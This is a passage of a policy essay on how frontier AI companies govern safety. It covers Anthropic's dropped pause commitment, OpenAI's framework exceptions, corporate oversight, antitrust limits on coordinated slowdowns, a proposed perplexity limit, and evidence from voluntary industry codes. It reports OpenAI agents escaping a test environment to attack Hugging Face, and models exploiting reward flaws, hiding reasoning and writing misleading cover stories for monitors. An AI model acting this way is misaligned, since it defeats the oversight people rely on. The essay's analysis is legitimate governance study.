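As Time magazine described the rule, Anthropic would have to pause if it led the AI race and its leaders considered the risk of catastrophe significant. Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted* (2026) notes that both conditions must hold at once. A company in second place would therefore never have to stop. If three companies adopted this rule and each believed another was ahead, none would pause, however dangerous their models were.

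Anthropic's main defence of the change is that stopping careful developers while careless ones continue could lead to "a world that is less safe". In a statement quoted by Firstpost, it also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed when that would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change inside Anthropic, replies that such specific commitments were a mistake and that ambitious goals work better.

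Karnofsky's reply is more convincing about safeguards that no company can build alone than as an excuse for breaking the promise to pause, because Anthropic already had competitors in 2023 and could have made the promise conditional on their behaviour from the start. The company changed the policy before it reached the levels at which the promise would have been hardest to keep. A framework that a company can rewrite whenever it likes may improve the company's habits, but it is not a credible commitment. By July 2026 the policy had reached version 3.4, which still had an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

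### OpenAI's exception for riskier competitors

OpenAI added an exception to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The Rundown AI explains that the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. To do so, OpenAI must announce the change, judge that it would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

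The exception makes some sense for misuse. If a criminal can already get dangerous help from a careless company's model, a careful company prevents little harm by refusing the same request. But the exception makes much less sense for accidents, because each poorly controlled model is a separate danger. Suppose five companies each have a 1 per cent chance of a serious accident each year. The chance of at least one accident in a year is 4.9 per cent. If one company becomes careless and its risk rises to 5 per cent, the total rises to 8.7 per cent. If the other four relax until they are barely safer than the careless one, the total approaches 22.6 per cent.

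In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face. The company then found early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" threshold for hacking in OpenAI's framework. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model learns by trial and error from rewards. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and extended its monitoring, which now uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors.

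Fortune (2026) reports that by early September OpenAI had begun to release GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated as a critical cybersecurity risk. The company gave something up for safety, but it tightened many of its safeguards only after an attack. Its closest monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools. OpenAI concluded that it needed an approach that "extends beyond" the existing framework.

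Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further in *An Alien Mind* (2026), arguing that no company has solved safety well enough to keep expanding its models at full speed for much longer. He wants auditors, government agencies or international bodies to enforce company frameworks as compulsory standards.

### Who can overrule the executives

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance investors' interests with a public purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) quotes Anthropic's purpose as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) explains that the legal form protects directors from investors who might sue them for putting safety before profit. It does less to make directors choose safety, because Delaware law, which governs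 both companies, lets only shareholders sue over how directors balance these interests. The public must therefore rely on whoever appoints the directors.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. Since a restructuring in October 2025, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation has appointed the operating company's directors and can remove them. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states, set conditions for allowing the restructuring. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission. The foundation's safety committee can halt a release.

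Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and can remove four of the company's seven directors. The seven co-founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on certain matters, enough to elect the other three directors.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints most directors | The foundation, which appoints all of them | The trust, which elects four of seven |
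| Who appoints the overseers | The foundation's own directors | The existing trustees |
| Overseers' financial interest | The foundation owned about 26 per cent of the company after the restructuring | Trustees hold no shares for themselves |
| Overseers' public filings | A yearly tax return | None required |

OpenAI's foundation has a conflict of interest because it owns a stake in the company. If withholding a model reduced OpenAI's value by $100bn, the foundation would lose about $26bn that it could have spent on charity. Anthropic's trustees don't have this conflict. But two state governments supervise OpenAI's foundation and can take it to court, while Anthropic's trust has no comparable public supervisor.

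The trust's majority is also less secure than it looks. One of its four seats was vacant in October 2026, which left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive could break a tie under the rules in force before the share sale. The board's nominating committee can also refuse to approve one designated director among the trust's four and put the decision to an employee vote. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using a stock-exchange exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee.

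OpenAI has shown that a legal power may be of little use in a crisis. On 17 November 2023 its non-profit board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and investors pressed for Altman's return. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that he was back four days later and that most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The board had clear authority to dismiss him, but it could not run the company without its staff. OpenAI's foundation has the same kind of power over the company today. Anthropic's trust has faced no comparable public test, and the employee vote might help executives if staff sided with them, as they did at OpenAI.

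Outsiders can see who holds these powers but little of how the holders use them. In early October 2026 the agreement that governs Anthropic's trust was not public. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) calls the trust opaque and says it can stop company decisions. Neither the trust nor OpenAI's safety committee has to tell the public when it objects to a release and the executives give way, so outsiders may not be able to tell an effective overseer from a passive one.

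### What competitors share

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI before OpenAI did. The company could decide for itself whether a project qualified, so competitors could not rely on the promise much.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The forum publishes advice on testing models and writing safety frameworks. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about ways to defeat a model's safeguards, people trying to misuse models, and model abilities that could threaten public safety.

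Members have good reason to share this information. A trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's, so a warning protects the recipient without taking customers from the sender. But a member that keeps its warnings secret can still benefit from everyone else's. The forum has not announced inspections like those nuclear plant operators carry out on each other.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models for dangerous behaviour and published the results. Each used the other's models through an ordinary developer API, with some safeguards relaxed, so neither had to reveal how its models worked. This reduced the commercial risk, but the tests did not cover unreleased models or how each company trains its models. Around the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its commercial terms, but said access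 for safety tests could continue.

### When caution may break competition law

An agreement to slow down is legally much riskier than an exchange of warnings. American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output, and courts often condemn such agreements without weighing their benefits. If two AI companies agreed to delay their next models by six months, customers would have fewer products to choose from in the meantime.

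A safety motive may not be enough of a defence under antitrust law. An engineers' society argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous construction, but the US Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978. Companies can also use joint work on safety to avoid spending money on it. In 1969 the US government sued the largest American carmakers, alleging that they had used a joint research programme on pollution controls to agree not to compete in installing them. The carmakers settled without admitting wrongdoing. AI companies could similarly agree that none would adopt an expensive safeguard until all of them did.

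Competition also has benefits that a slowdown might reduce. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on AI, but it also says that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. If three leading companies agreed on a pause, they might protect their own lead as well as the public.

Companies can lower the legal risk in several ways. American regulators said in 2014 that sharing technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to break antitrust law, and warnings about AI misuse are similar. Each company can also set its limit independently, as members of the banks' climate alliance did with their targets, but this defence weakens the more firmly a company ties its limit to the others'.

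The government could remove much of the antitrust risk. Congress could require the limits by law, or the companies could ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would sue. The Defense Production Act of 1950 also gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they follow a voluntary agreement the government has sponsored under the act.

### Doubts among the staff

By November 2026, some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI thought their companies urgently needed to slow down. More than two dozen sources told Axios that many staff no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models entirely. Several feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

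The sources described models that exploit flaws in their rewards, hide their reasoning, or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI answered that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

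The sources are anonymous, and worried employees may be more likely to talk to a reporter, so the article cannot show how many employees share these views. But the companies' own disclosures support some of what it reports. Pachocki had written in September that OpenAI was becoming less able to rely on reading its models' reasoning. The attack on Hugging Face also began inside a test, so a limit that applies only at release would not prevent a similar one.

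### A limit based on predicting text

On 30 November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. They said OpenAI's pause in training in September had come "at a real competitive cost".

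The proposed measure is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text. Suppose a model gives the correct fragment a probability of one in two the first time and one in eight the second. Its perplexity is the square root of 2 × 8, or 4, so its average uncertainty is the same as in a choice between four equally likely fragments. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is about 1.39 here and falls as predictions improve.

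Loss is useful as a measure because researchers can calculate it before a model goes through reinforcement learning, and it usually falls predictably as they add computing power. A company can therefore estimate before an expensive training run whether the model will cross a limit. OpenAI also published its past scores, although Pachocki acknowledged that this gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

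Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with his company's own scores and an offer to collaborate. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan argues that loss does not capture much of a model's capability, because it does not reflect reinforcement learning. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives an example from his figures. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, both had a loss of about 0.904 but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index, so a limit based on loss would have treated them the same.

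Kaplan also warns that such a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. This is plausible because reinforcement learning can teach models to exploit flaws in their rewards. OpenAI's experience also suggests that a partial restriction shifts work elsewhere. When it restricted some of its training in the summer, the computing power "moved rather than stopped", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

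In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress would continue under a fixed limit on perplexity. Among downloadable reasoning models, those with the same perplexity improved 52 per cent as fast as the best models did, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the best models would otherwise gain 10 points a year on a capability index, they would still gain about 5 under the limit. Ivanov doubts that the result carries over to the leading companies' private models. Under a limit, these companies would also put more effort into other ways of improving their models, so progress might slow by less than half.

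### Checking the limit and responding to breaches

A limit also needs to be verified, because a company would gain by making its model look less capable than it is. Each company currently calculates loss on its own private code, so their figures are not comparable. A company could report a higher loss by choosing code that is harder to predict.

The way a model divides text also changes its score. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 characters equally well, with a total loss of 200. One divides the text into 200 fragments, for a loss of 1.0 per fragment, and the other into 250, for a loss of 0.8. If the limit were a minimum of 0.9 per fragment, only the second would break it. A fair test would therefore measure loss per character, on a secret text held by an independent evaluator. The evaluator would also need to know about every large training run, or a company could submit a weaker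 model and hide its best one. Kaplan suggests placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, which would make hiding a model harder.

The safeguards need checking too. OpenAI wants the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but the staff who spoke to Mills said the most advanced models sometimes mislead their monitors. An evaluator could measure perplexity exactly and still struggle to tell whether a company should be allowed to pass the limit.

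Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026) dismisses the proposal in *People must remain in control of the future* as a fancy way of saying that "there are no limits". That criticism is too harsh for an opening proposal, especially one from a company that published its own scores. But if signatories could loosen the limit by their own judgement, it would have the same weakness as Anthropic's promise to pause.

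The less likely a company is to be caught breaking a limit, the larger the penalty needed to deter it. If a company would gain $2bn by secretly exceeding the limit and has a one-in-four chance of being caught, the penalty must be more than $8bn. If evaluators inside the company raise that chance to four in five, the penalty only has to exceed $2.5bn.

AI companies cannot fine each other, and jointly refusing to deal with a company that broke the limit could violate antitrust law. They could abandon their own limits, but this would punish the public along with the offender. Governments have better options, though OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about how much power to give them. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) notes that under OpenAI's plan for a federal law, published in June, a government agency would have to evaluate models before release but could not block their release.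 If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Anthropic's plan would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. An American law would have limited reach over models that foreign companies train abroad. Pachocki's September essay calls on governments worldwide to make international coordination on AI development a top priority.

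## What studies of many partnerships and pledges found

Famous cases give a misleading picture of how often partnerships work, because people write more about successes and scandals than about schemes that did nothing. Suppose ten out of 100 partnerships succeed. If researchers describe eight of the successes and four of the failures, two-thirds of those they describe will have worked, although the true rate is one in ten. Researchers can avoid this error by examining every partnership on a register, or by comparing companies that joined a scheme with companies that did not.

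### The Johannesburg partnerships

The 2002 Johannesburg summit produced a register of more than 340 partnerships for sustainable development. Philipp Pattberg, Frank Biermann, Sander Chan and Ayşem Mert assessed them in a 2012 book, and *Transnational multistakeholder partnerships for sustainable development* (Pattberg and Widerberg, 2015) summarises the results. More than five years after the partnerships began, about 38 per cent had little or no measurable output. Another 86 partnerships had produced something, but nothing directly related to their stated goals.

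Those two groups together included 211 partnerships. Friends of Governance, a forum on sustainable development, gives the sample size as 330, which leaves 119 partnerships whose output matched their aims.

| Output | Partnerships | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Little or none | 125 | 38% |
| Some, but unrelated to stated goals | 86 | 26% |
| Some, and related to stated goals | 119 | 36% |

Only 30 per cent of the partnerships appeared to have staff, and 15 per cent reported a budget plan. The summit's organisers had hoped to attract new money, but Hale and Mauzerall found in *Thinking Globally and Acting Locally* that most of the early funding came from governments and less than 1 per cent from the private sector.

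Producing output is a low standard, since a partnership can publish a handbook that changes nothing. But registering a partnership took little effort, so the list probably included ideas that nobody seriously tried to carry out. The figures are therefore good evidence that announcing a partnership often produces no results, but weaker evidence about partnerships that have money and staff.

Pattberg and Widerberg count Gavi and the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber from responsibly managed forests, as highly effective exceptions. They recommend precise goals, steady funding, professional management and regular monitoring. *Partnerships for sustainability in contemporary global governance* (2022) also reports that partnerships with fairly concrete, limited targets strongly emphasize meeting them. This advice is sensible, but partners may find it easier to set precise goals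 for easier problems. If so, some of the success credited to precise goals is due to the problems being easier to solve.

### The chemical industry's code

Researchers can test Responsible Care, a code for American chemical companies, more strictly because they can compare members' pollution with that of other companies. In 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent by 1990. The industry's main trade association launched Responsible Care in 1989 and required all its members to adopt it.

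The code contained more than 100 management practices but did not say how much a company should cut its pollution. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the association had never expelled a member for failing to follow the code. One of the association's directors described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". One reason for the lack of sanctions was competition law, which later constrained the banks' climate alliance too.

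King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the reports of toxic releases that American plants must file. They gave more weight to more dangerous chemicals, then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally release. A plant that released 130 units when the normal amount was 100 counted as dirtier than its peers.

By this measure, members were already dirtier than similar companies when Responsible Care began, so comparing the two groups' pollution would have made the code look harmful even if it had no effect. King and Lenox instead compared how fast companies improved, allowing for their size and how dirty they were to begin with. Members improved more slowly than non-members.

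The difference could still have come from some lasting feature of the members that the data did not capture, so the researchers also compared companies with themselves before and after they joined or left. The result was no longer statistically significant, but most members had joined at the start, so this test relied on the few companies that changed status later. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying that the code made members worse, and more confident that it had not made them better.

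Total releases across the industry, weighted by toxicity, fell by almost half over the period. The association could truthfully have cited large cuts by its members, but other companies made large cuts too. King and Lenox also suggest that the code may have led critics to put more pressure on companies outside it. If so, comparing members with non-members would understate the code's benefit.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, dealt with selection differently. A company joins Responsible Care with all its plants, so conditions at one plant can affect whether another becomes a member. If strict local rules force a company to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining then costs the company less, which makes its Louisiana plant more likely to become a member even though nothing has changed there. The researchers used such differences to estimate the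 effect of membership separately from a plant's own reasons for cutting pollution.

They followed 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that membership did not reduce pollution per employee on average. In some versions of the analysis, membership raised toxic air pollution per employee by 7 to 9 per cent, more than the average plant's annual cut of 6 per cent. The method assumes that a company doesn't apply what it learns in one state to its plants in another. But two teams using different methods found no benefit, so the code probably achieved little in its first decade.

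### A standard with outside audits

The International Organization for Standardization introduced the ISO 14001 standard in 1996. A plant that wants a certificate must review its effect on the environment, assign responsibility for improving it and plan how to correct problems. An outside auditor then checks this system and returns every year. Setting up the system and having it audited cost between $25,000 and more than $100,000 per plant. Like Responsible Care, the standard sets no limit on pollution.

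In *Covenants with weak swords*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied more than 3,000 large American sources of air pollution and found that certified plants reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. The result held when they allowed for each plant's past emissions and legal violations, and for the possibility that cleaner plants were more likely to seek a certificate.

In a companion study, *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), the same researchers examined whether 3,709 plants obeyed clean air law. Only 151 were certified. The researchers estimated how likely each plant was to seek certification, based on factors including its size, past record and frequency of inspections. They used this estimate to separate the effect of certification from the effect of being the kind of plant that applies for it.

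Certified plants broke the rules 11.4 per cent of the time and other plants 12.5 per cent, a difference of about four days a year. After statistical adjustment, the estimated benefit of certification rose to about 25 days a year. The increase is plausible, because plants with a mixed record were more likely to apply than plants that had always complied. But most of the estimated benefit depends on the statistical model rather than on a difference in the raw data.

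Nemati, Zheng and Hu, in *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*, list four studies that found no link between ISO 14001 certification and environmental performance. In the published version of their own study of makers of cars, aircraft and other transport equipment, Nemati and colleagues (2019) conclude that encouraging certification might reduce the pollution large firms release on site. They suggest that governments may need regulation or financial incentives instead for small firms and for waste sent elsewhere.

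### The UN Global Compact

The United Nations launched the Global Compact in 2000 to encourage companies to respect human rights and labour standards and protect the environment. It later added a principle against corruption. A company joins by sending a letter from its chief executive and must then report on its progress every year, but nobody verifies the reports. Until 2009, the Compact removed a new member only after four years without a report.

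Georg Kell, who ran the Compact, said it had kept its "entry barrier intentionally low" so that companies with serious problems could join and learn from others. Its critics accuse members of "bluewashing", or using the UN's blue flag to improve their image. Common Dreams (2011) reported that the UN's own Joint Inspection Unit also criticised the Compact for monitoring members too little.

Berliner and Prakash (2014), in *"Bluewashing" the Firm?*, followed 2,950 American companies from 2000 to 2010, using ratings that investors also consult. The ratings count "strengths", such as a recycling programme or a human-rights policy, separately from "concerns", such as hazardous waste or disputes over labour conditions at suppliers. A company can add a policy cheaply, but dealing with hazardous waste usually costs much more.

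Before joining, members already scored higher than other companies on both strengths and concerns, so Berliner and Prakash compared how much each group's scores changed. After joining, members gained more strengths than non-members, but also more concerns. The researchers also matched members with non-members of similar size, profit and industry.

A third test used the number of companies in the same industry that had already joined, in the United States and seven other countries. Companies often copy their peers, so this number affects whether a company joins. The test assumes that it doesn't affect the company's ratings in any other way. That is doubtful if a scandal both leads many companies in an industry to join and makes raters more critical of the whole industry.

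The estimates pointed in the same direction but varied greatly in size. Only 42 of the companies were members. Well-known companies also attract more criticism, so some of the increase in concerns may reflect closer attention rather than worse conduct. The study provides stronger evidence that membership did not solve members' most serious problems than that it made those problems worse.

### What audits and penalties add

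| Scheme | Outside check | Penalty | Members compared with non-members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | None | Expulsion, never used | No faster improvement |
| ISO 14001 | Yearly audit | Loss of the certificate | Less pollution in some studies, no difference in others |
| UN Global Compact | None | Removal for not reporting | More policies, but more serious concerns too |

The comparison suggests that outside audits help, even when the penalty is mild. A company that only has to describe its own efforts can free ride, enjoying the reputation of a scheme without doing the work. Outside audits make this harder. Regulators and plant managers repeatedly told Potoski and Prakash that such audits deterred deliberate neglect.

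But the three schemes differ in more than their audits. ISO 14001 is expensive, so companies that don't intend to use it may never apply. The studies also measured different things over different years. Responsible Care allows a cleaner comparison, before and after it made outside certification compulsory. That requirement took full effect in 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) used data on 821 plants from before and after the change. According to Berliner and Prakash, an early version of that study found that members began to pollute less than non-members once outsiders were checking them.

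The industry had several reasons for the change. In 1988, 87 per cent of the code went beyond the law, but by 2002 regulation had caught up and only 25 per cent did, according to the trade magazine Quality Digest. Progress had also levelled off in some areas, and critics wanted independent oversight. Nearly 1,200 plants now undergo outside audits, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025). The council, as the trade association is now called, also reports that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6 per cent since 2017. It does not compare them with non-members, a weakness shared by the early claims about banks' lending.

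A scheme can sometimes work without auditors if outsiders can see the results. In the 1990s the EPA's 33/50 programme asked companies to cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals by a third and then by half. Anyone could follow their progress in the public register of toxic releases. Berliner and Prakash cite research showing that participants cut these releases more than other companies did. Human-rights policies and AI companies' security measures are much harder for outsiders to observe, so promises about them need auditors more.

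King and Lenox argue that the people who impose penalties should be well informed but independent of the industry. They contrast Responsible Care with INPO, the nuclear operators' institute, which had the backing of a regulator that could close a plant. An audit may offer less protection when the company being audited pays for it, as the experiment with Indian factories showed.

### Human-rights initiatives

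In 2020 the non-profit MSI Integrity published *Not Fit-for-Purpose*, a review of 40 international initiatives that set human-rights standards for companies. Many of them bring companies and NGOs together to deal with problems such as forced labour or unsafe factories. After a decade of research, MSI Integrity concluded that these initiatives can be useful for discussion and learning but have not been effective at holding companies to account or protecting people from abuse.

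MSI Integrity found that few initiatives gave workers and local communities a place on their governing bodies. The initiatives' methods of detecting abuse were often inadequate, and many offered victims no effective way to complain and obtain a remedy. MSI Integrity called on governments to regulate companies instead of relying on such initiatives.

Most of this evidence concerns how the initiatives are designed and run. Unlike the pollution studies, it does not compare similar companies inside and outside a scheme, so it cannot show how much abuse would have occurred without the initiatives. Some initiatives may have prevented abuse without anyone recording the effect. But the weaknesses still matter, because an initiative can hardly protect workers if it has no reliable way to learn what is happening to them.

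### Who chooses the participants

Some critics would object to multistakeholder governance even if it worked better. Harris Gleckman of the University of Massachusetts Boston sets out their case in the Transnational Institute's *Multi-stakeholderism* (2016). The institute, a research and campaigning organisation in Amsterdam, opposes the World Economic Forum's 2010 plan for global governance.

Gleckman's first objection is that the organisation that starts a multistakeholder body usually chooses which companies and NGOs take part, and tends to leave out those likely to oppose its approach. At a UN conference, by contrast, each government names its own delegate. Suppose 100 NGOs work on a problem and 20 support a company's plan for solving it. If the company chooses four NGOs for a board, all four may support the plan even though the other 80 NGOs do not. The board can then define the problem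 so narrowly that the company's product looks like the best answer.

He also argues that these bodies make it unclear who is responsible. Governments have legal duties that developed over centuries, and many must answer to a parliament. Nobody has settled which of those duties a company or charity takes on when it helps to govern, or who is liable if the work goes badly. Participants often have no obligation to pay for what they have agreed to do. Some developing countries have similarly accused rich ones of using partnerships to avoid their responsibility to provide aid.

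Gleckman also fears that multistakeholder bodies weaken decisions made between governments, because a group of companies, NGOs and willing states can start work without anyone else's approval. His example is the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which raised a lot of new money but, in his view, also threatened the legitimacy of the World Health Organization. He objects less to consultation.

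In *The Great Takeover*, Manahan and Kumar (2021) extend the argument to education, health, food, the environment and the internet. They say the word "stakeholder" hides important differences between people whose rights are at risk, companies that answer to shareholders and governments that are supposed to represent their citizens. They wrote for a coalition of campaign groups that already opposed the trend, so their survey is more useful for its arguments than as a neutral measure of how far companies have taken over.

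The evidence from Johannesburg only partly supports the critics. Pattberg and Widerberg found that governments and international organisations led most of the partnerships, so they reject the idea that the approach simply privatised governance. But the partnerships did little to include previously excluded groups, and some promoted disputed technologies such as nuclear energy and PVC plastic. A company can also strongly influence a partnership without leading it or paying for much of it, especially if the other members depend on its knowledge.

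### Deadlock and design

Defenders of multistakeholder governance reply that governments are often deadlocked and that many don't represent their people well. According to a government-led 2007 study, which the Transnational Institute itself quotes, such cooperation can help to "overcome stalemate". For example, a charity's offer kept the idea of the nuclear fuel reserve alive while governments argued.

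On average, the Johannesburg partnerships did not create new rules where governments had left gaps, and they did little to carry out existing rules. Deadlock between governments often reflects a real conflict of interests, which remains when companies and charities join the talks. COVAX had the support of all three sectors but could not stop governments from blocking vaccine exports.

The point about representation is a fair criticism of the UN, where a dictatorship's delegate has the same vote as a democracy's, but it is a weaker defence of multistakeholder bodies, whose members are usually unelected. An NGO may speak for people whose government ignores them, but those people generally cannot replace the NGO if it represents them badly.

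Supporters also argue that good design can limit corporate capture. The Forest Stewardship Council divides its voting power equally between economic, social and environmental members, so companies cannot outvote the other two groups. Gleckman acknowledges that the council has transformed a significant part of the timber market, but says it has struggled to keep its governance vibrant. The Montreal Protocol limits capture by letting industry experts advise on substitutes while governments decide.

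Manahan and Kumar accept that multistakeholder processes can work under the right conditions. The problem must be clearly defined and too large for any one party to solve, and everyone must share relevant information. Each party must also have enough power to at least partly undermine a result that goes against its interests. They think these conditions are rare, and MSI Integrity's findings on human-rights initiatives are consistent with that view. Companies and governments that start a scheme usually write its rules, so they have to give up some control before workers or local communities can have that power.
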